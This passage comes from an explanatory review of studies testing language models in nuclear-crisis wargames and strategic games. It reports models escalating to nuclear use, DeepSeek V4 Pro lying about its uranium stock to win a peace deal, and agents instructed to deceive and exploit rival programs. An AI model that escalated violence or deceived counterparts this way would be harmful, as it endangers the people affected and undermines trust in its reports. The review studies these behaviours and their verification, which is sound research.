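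Panda and Reddie attribute the models' escalation to the text they learn from. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and official statements exaggerate how willing governments are to use nuclear weapons. Strategists have written much less about how to end a nuclear war or live with defeat. If this explanation is right, developers might make models more restrained by changing what they learn from. Panda and Reddie admit that it is hard to know why a model acts as it does. They also describe Payne as suggesting that training on human feedback makes models escalate, but Payne suggests it may explain GPT-5.2's restraint.

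The rules of Payne's game may explain much of the escalation. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, so a model that held back while its rival escalated lost ground. A lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. An all-out nuclear attack could win the game if the other side did not launch one on the same turn. In the earlier threshold A/(A + B), A is the harm from a needless fight. A was small here because the game barely penalized nuclear war, so a lenient default offered little benefit.

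Rules like these are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because older models also escalated in a different simulation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts how Rivera and colleagues tested five of them, including GPT-4, in 2024. All five tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common and violent ones were rare.

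Twenty-one games are also too few to give precise rates, and developers have since replaced all three models Payne tested. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tested 15 models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in 54 matches of a small strategy game. In each match, two models gathered resources on a partly hidden map and tried to destroy each other's base. Nuclear launches decided 46 matches, and in all of them only the winner launched. No losing model fired in case its opponent was about to.

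Ricci attributes most of this apparent restraint to the rules. Launches were secret, and the early-warning signal existed in only two of the matches and never went off, so the losers had no alarm to misread. A player could also launch only with a finished silo, enough uranium and the location of the enemy base. A player that had all three could win by launching, so it did not need fear as a motive.

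The scoring also discouraged peace. A win was worth 3 points, an agreed peace 1 point to each side and a loss nothing. Two evenly matched players would average 1.5 points by fighting, so both had reason to refuse peace. Models accepted only one of 14 peace offers. In the match where peace was accepted, DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have the 25 units of uranium needed for a launch when it had 24, and GLM 5.2, which had 11, agreed to peace. Fearon's puzzle about war does not arise in this game because fighting destroys nothing that the players could have shared.

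### Decisions without an opponent

Models chose nuclear weapons much less often when they had no game to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a state should do in 76 crisis scenarios. The models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. They recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

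Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% arises because the first figure counts decisions and the second counts games. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The pressure to win and an escalating rival could plausibly account for the rest. A system that seems safe on any single decision may therefore be dangerous over a long crisis.

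The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. This is a problem for mutual inspection, because a rival that ran a copy of the system once might see it hold back and then face a nuclear threat from the real one. Running the copy many times would reveal the odds but not the actual decision. Consistency also doesn't guarantee safety, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

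Details that a designer might overlook also changed the results. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real policies, but two rivals using the same model could not assume that it would be equally lenient when advising each of them. When added sentences said that the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option, the share of these answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

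According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. Developers may therefore be able to make a model more restrained fairly easily, but an opponent or a careless operator might undo the change just as easily.

None of this work measures how well a model judges an uncertain alarm. Jensen and colleagues gave models no option to ask for more information and had no human answers for comparison. Neither they nor Payne varied how reliable a warning was or instructed a model to hold back when it was unsure. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested ways to curb escalation in a 14-day wargame, but with only one small model. It did not measure whether the simulated nations still achieved their other aims, so it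 cannot show whether calmer behaviour left them open to exploitation.

A more direct test could build on Payne's simulation, whose code is public. Researchers could give one side a lenient default, vary the accident rate, and let the other side read that default in half of the games. They would also have to make nuclear war harmful to both sides, since otherwise the game's rules would punish restraint, as they did in the original.

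### Forgiveness and noise in simpler games

Simpler games make it easier to see how models respond to a single hostile move. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that GPT-4 tended to be unforgiving after one defection and did not adjust its play to how likely the game was to continue. People normally cooperate more when future rounds are likely.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested how an agent responds to a sudden betrayal. Two agents repeatedly chose quantities, and each could raise its own profit at the other's expense by choosing a larger one. In round 6 the experimenters forced one agent's quantity up to 5.625, and the other agent retaliated by choosing 5. In the next round the experimenters cut the first agent's quantity to 2.5, and the other returned to the cooperative level of 3.75. The agent forgave quickly, but only after its counterpart made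 a generous move. A rule like this would have had little chance of restoring peace in Payne's simulation, where no model even admitted to an accident.

Models also play inconsistently. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared each model's play in ten-round games with the standard strategy it most resembled. The models departed from that strategy in 7% to 21% of rounds, with the small models Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano near the top of the range. An observer who correctly identified the strategy of either small model would still mispredict about one move in five. In the earlier calculation for a program that simulates its counterpart, no amount of generosity was safe at an error rate of 20%. Better knowledge of a particular model might reduce the errors, since some departures could follow a pattern that the standard strategies miss.

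### Models that read each other's strategies

Language models can already support a limited form of mutual inspection. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, one player decides whether to split a sum of money equally or keep it all, and the other has no say. Each player's strategy is a short written document. In a tournament of nine strategies, Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and worked out what the deciding player's strategy required.

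The winning strategy shared only with players that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came eighth, ahead only of the selfish strategy, which never shared. The selfish strategy and three conditional ones took everything from the strategy that always shared. One of the conditional strategies, PrudentBot, did so because it punished any player that was generous to defectors. A system that is lenient towards everyone can therefore lose the cooperation of other cooperative systems.

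When two copies of the winning strategy met, each would share if the other would. That rule was consistent with both copies sharing and with both keeping everything, so it did not determine the outcome. Claude chose sharing, in effect adding a lenient default that the strategy's text had left out.

Some strategies' tests for hostility also occasionally flagged cooperative players as hostile. Under the paper's payoffs, a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. A strategy therefore lost much more when another player wrongly judged it hostile than when it shared with someone who would not share back. Those payoffs favour giving others the benefit of the doubt, unlike the payoffs in a standoff where a first strike could disarm the other side.

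Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well models read code and also studied how they use that ability. Agents running on the open model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other over ten rounds of ten moves each. Before each new round, an agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it would help.

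The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round, then relied much more on their opponents' past behaviour. In a standoff there may be no past behaviour to learn from, so a system would have to rely on reading code, which these programs soon largely stopped doing.

The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount of payoff to the other two types. They often added defences against tricks they had found in an opponent's previous program. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation and used feints most often, but they did not do much better than their opponents. These results are more encouraging than GPT-5.2's defeats in Payne's simulation, but these agents could fix a weakness before the next round, which a standoff may not allow.

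Cooperation also depended on the game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to simulate a changing population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, where a player who took the other's coin gained one point and the other lost two, the plain payoff-maximisers displaced both.

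### Evidence from outside simulations

None of these studies documents a real standoff between AI systems that could inspect each other. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but add that language models may still shape the advice those humans receive. Inspecting such a model may not reveal how it would act in a crisis, whether the inspector is its owner or a rival. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that there is not yet a way to verify whether an advanced model in military use would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.
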